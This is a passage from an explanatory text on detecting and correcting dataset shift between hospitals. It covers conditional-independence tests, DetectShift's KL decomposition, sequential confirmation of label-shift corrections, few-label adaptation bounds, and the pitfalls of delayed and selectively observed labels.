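Shah and Peters suggest a test that uses predictions instead of bins. One model predicts the diagnosis from x, and another predicts the hospital from x. The test checks whether the product of the two prediction errors, averaged across patients, is zero. If T's patients are ill more often than S's patients with the same x, the average will be positive. The test has approximately the right false-alarm rate in large samples if both models are accurate enough (roughly, if the product of their mean squared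 errors shrinks faster than 1/n). It can miss violations that cancel out, such as T's doctors diagnosing pneumonia more readily in young patients and less readily in old ones.

### DetectShift

An engineer usually wants to know which part of the distribution changed, since that determines the correction. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, developed a method called DetectShift that tests each part separately. It measures change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same, and which splits in two ways:

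change in p(x, y) = change in p(x) + change in p(y|x) = change in p(y) + change in p(x|y)

DetectShift estimates the changes in p(x, y), p(x) and p(y), for which it can train classifiers to tell source cases from target cases, and finds the other two by subtraction. For the rapid test, the exact values are:

| Change from S to T | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution, p(x, y) | 0.37 | 0.10 |
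| Inputs, p(x) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Label given input, p(y\|x) | 0.27 | 0 |
| Labels, p(y) | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Input given label, p(x\|y) | 0 | 0.08 |

Unlabelled data supply only the row for p(x), which is the same in both columns.

To decide whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, DetectShift compares it with estimates from altered data:

1. For p(x, y), p(x) and p(y), shuffle the records of which hospital each case came from.
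2. For p(x|y), shuffle those records separately among ill patients and among healthy ones.
3. For p(y|x), fit a model of the diagnosis given x, and replace T's diagnoses with random draws from it.

When the labels are discrete, shuffling controls the false-alarm rate exactly. The test of p(y|x) cannot shuffle labels among patients with the same x, because each x may occur only once. It therefore depends on the fitted model. Maia Polo and colleagues bound its false-alarm rate by the chosen level plus the distance between the real and simulated joint distributions of all the test labels. That distance can be large even when the model is nearly right. If the model gives every patient a 50% chance of illness and the true chance is 55%, the bound rises from 5% to about 43% with 100 test patients from T.

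In one experiment, the source contained handwritten digits from one collection and the target mixed in up to 50% from another. DetectShift found a change in p(x) but no clear change in p(y|x), and importance weighting then improved a classifier's accuracy on the target. This is a sensible use of the test, but the result does not prove covariate shift, since each data set had only about 310 test images and the theorem of Shah and Peters still applies.

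### Confirming a correction as outcomes arrive

Sometimes the engineer already has a correction in mind, perhaps because T's health authority has reported a prevalence of 90%. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, gives a way to check such a proposal one outcome at a time:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, fix the class weights w(y), the proposed p_T(y) / p_S(y).
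2. Multiply the source model's probability of each diagnosis by its weight, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. When a patient's diagnosis arrives, divide the probability that the corrected model gave it by the probability that the source model gave it.
4. Multiply these ratios together as they come in, and stop if the product exceeds 20.

If the source model's probabilities are correct for T, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The engineer can therefore check it after every patient, although checking that often would invalidate a test designed for a fixed sample size.

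In the rapid-test example, the weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, and the ratios are:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Negative test | 4.2 | 0.47 |

Under label shift, the logarithm of the product grows by 0.27 per patient on average, the same as for p(y|x) in the previous table. Since ln(20) is 3.0, confirming the correction should take about 11 patients.

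Choi stresses that crossing the threshold supports the correction over the source model without showing that the correction is exactly right. The worthless test kits are an example. Each ratio equals w(y) divided by a number that depends only on x, so the product depends on how many patients are ill and how many test positive, but not on whether the ill patients are the ones who test positive. With worthless kits, both counts are the same on average as under label shift, so the product would grow just as fast and support a label-shift correction even though label shift is false. The test's conclusion would still be correct, because the corrected model would predict better than the source model.

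The false-alarm guarantee also requires the source model's probabilities to be accurate. In Choi's simulations, where the model predicted a number instead of a class, the false-alarm rate after 200 outcomes was 3.25%. The rate rose to 36.45% when the source model understated the variance by a factor of two, and to 90.65% when it did so by a factor of four. An engineer could mistake overconfidence that was already present at S for a shift at T.

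### When a few labels are enough to adapt

T may prefer to use its labels to improve the model. If the relationship between the hospitals is arbitrary, a few labels cannot guarantee a good model, even with unlimited data from S and unlimited unlabelled inputs from T. In *When few labeled target data suffice*, Ha and Chen (2025) analyse how this changes if the shift is limited to a few directions.

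A linear model can predict a number, such as the severity of a disease, from d measurements that the disease influences. A learner with data from the target domain T alone needs on the order of d labels, and unlabelled inputs do not reduce that number in the worst case. But if only r aspects of the process that generates the data have changed, the learner can start from a model fitted without target labels and use the labels to adjust only those aspects. With 1,000 measurements and 5 changed aspects, it needs on the order of 5 labels instead of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

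| What changed at T | How the method limits the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Hidden factors, such as scanner effects, add variation in r directions | Unlabelled inputs from S and T reveal the directions |
| A few of the links between measurements | The method allows only small, sparse changes to the source model |
| How the disease shows up in the measurements | Several source hospitals that differ in the same ways reveal the directions |

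In the last row, T must differ from the sources only in ways that the sources also differ from one another. All three methods also need large source samples, and each suits one kind of change. For engineers who do not know which kind they face, Ha and Chen propose fitting several adjusted models and choosing between them with a separate set of labelled target cases. The number of extra labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, as it did with Hoeffding's inequality above. If none of the assumptions holds, all the models may be poor, but the engineers can at least detect that with the separate labels.

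Target labels can also protect the learner from a misleading source. For a fixed class H of VC dimension v, there is a procedure whose excess target error is, up to constants, at most the smaller of

(v/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)) + excess target error of S's best rule, and (v/n_T)^(1/2)

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of labelled cases and ρ is Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent. Suppose v is 10, ρ is 1, and there are 100,000 cases from S and 1,000 from T. If S's best rule costs 2 points at T, the source route gives about 3 points of excess error and the target route 10. If S's best rule costs 30 points, the procedure falls back on the target labels and still achieves about 10. It does not need to know in advance which case applies.

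In *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) proved that this bound cannot be improved in general. They also considered a learner that must also choose H from a series of increasingly rich classes. Someone who knew how well each class transfers from S to T could pick the best one. They showed that a learner with only the samples sometimes cannot come close to that result, even with labels from both hospitals. Knowing how the hospitals are related therefore remains useful after T has begun to collect labels.

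### Late, selective and outdated labels

These calculations assume that T can immediately obtain the diagnosis of any patient it picks, but many outcomes take time. Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a customer would fall 30 days behind on a payment within the next three months. From February 2020, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up more of the total shift, which the researchers tentatively attribute to banks' relief measures during the pandemic. But the outcomes for February's customers were not complete until May. An analyst in early March would have had complete outcomes only for customers recorded up to early December, before the pandemic reached Brazil.

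Other outcomes are never observed, because earlier decisions determine who gets a label. Suppose T's doctors order a confirmatory scan for 40% of patients, mostly the obvious cases, and the model is right about 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 78%, but its accuracy on the labelled patients is 90%, and collecting more labels the same way would only narrow the margin of error around 90%. If the doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, T can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of patient they rarely scan. This correction doesn't work if the doctors also respond to something nobody records, such as how unwell a patient looks.

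*Beyond the Training Distribution* examines the same problem in source labels, using records from US intensive care units. The outcomes were laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. At some hospitals, correcting for both the missing labels and the change in patients gave a clearly higher estimate of the model's error than correcting for the missing labels alone. Nobody could check which estimate was right, because the untested patients had no results. In simulations where an unrecorded factor influenced both who got tested and the outcome, every method became more biased as that influence grew. If T can choose whom to diagnose, it can avoid this problem by sampling patients at random, whether or not their doctors ordered the test.

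Even a perfect random sample describes T only at the time of sampling. If T changes its scanners the following month, its old labelled patients become another source. T could take a new sample of 246 patients every quarter. But if each estimate has a margin of 5 points, the difference between two quarters has a margin of about 7, so a smaller fall in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. If outcomes also take three months to arrive and accuracy falls the day after a sample is taken, the next quarter's sample is the first to reflect the fall, and its results will not be complete until six months after the fall began.
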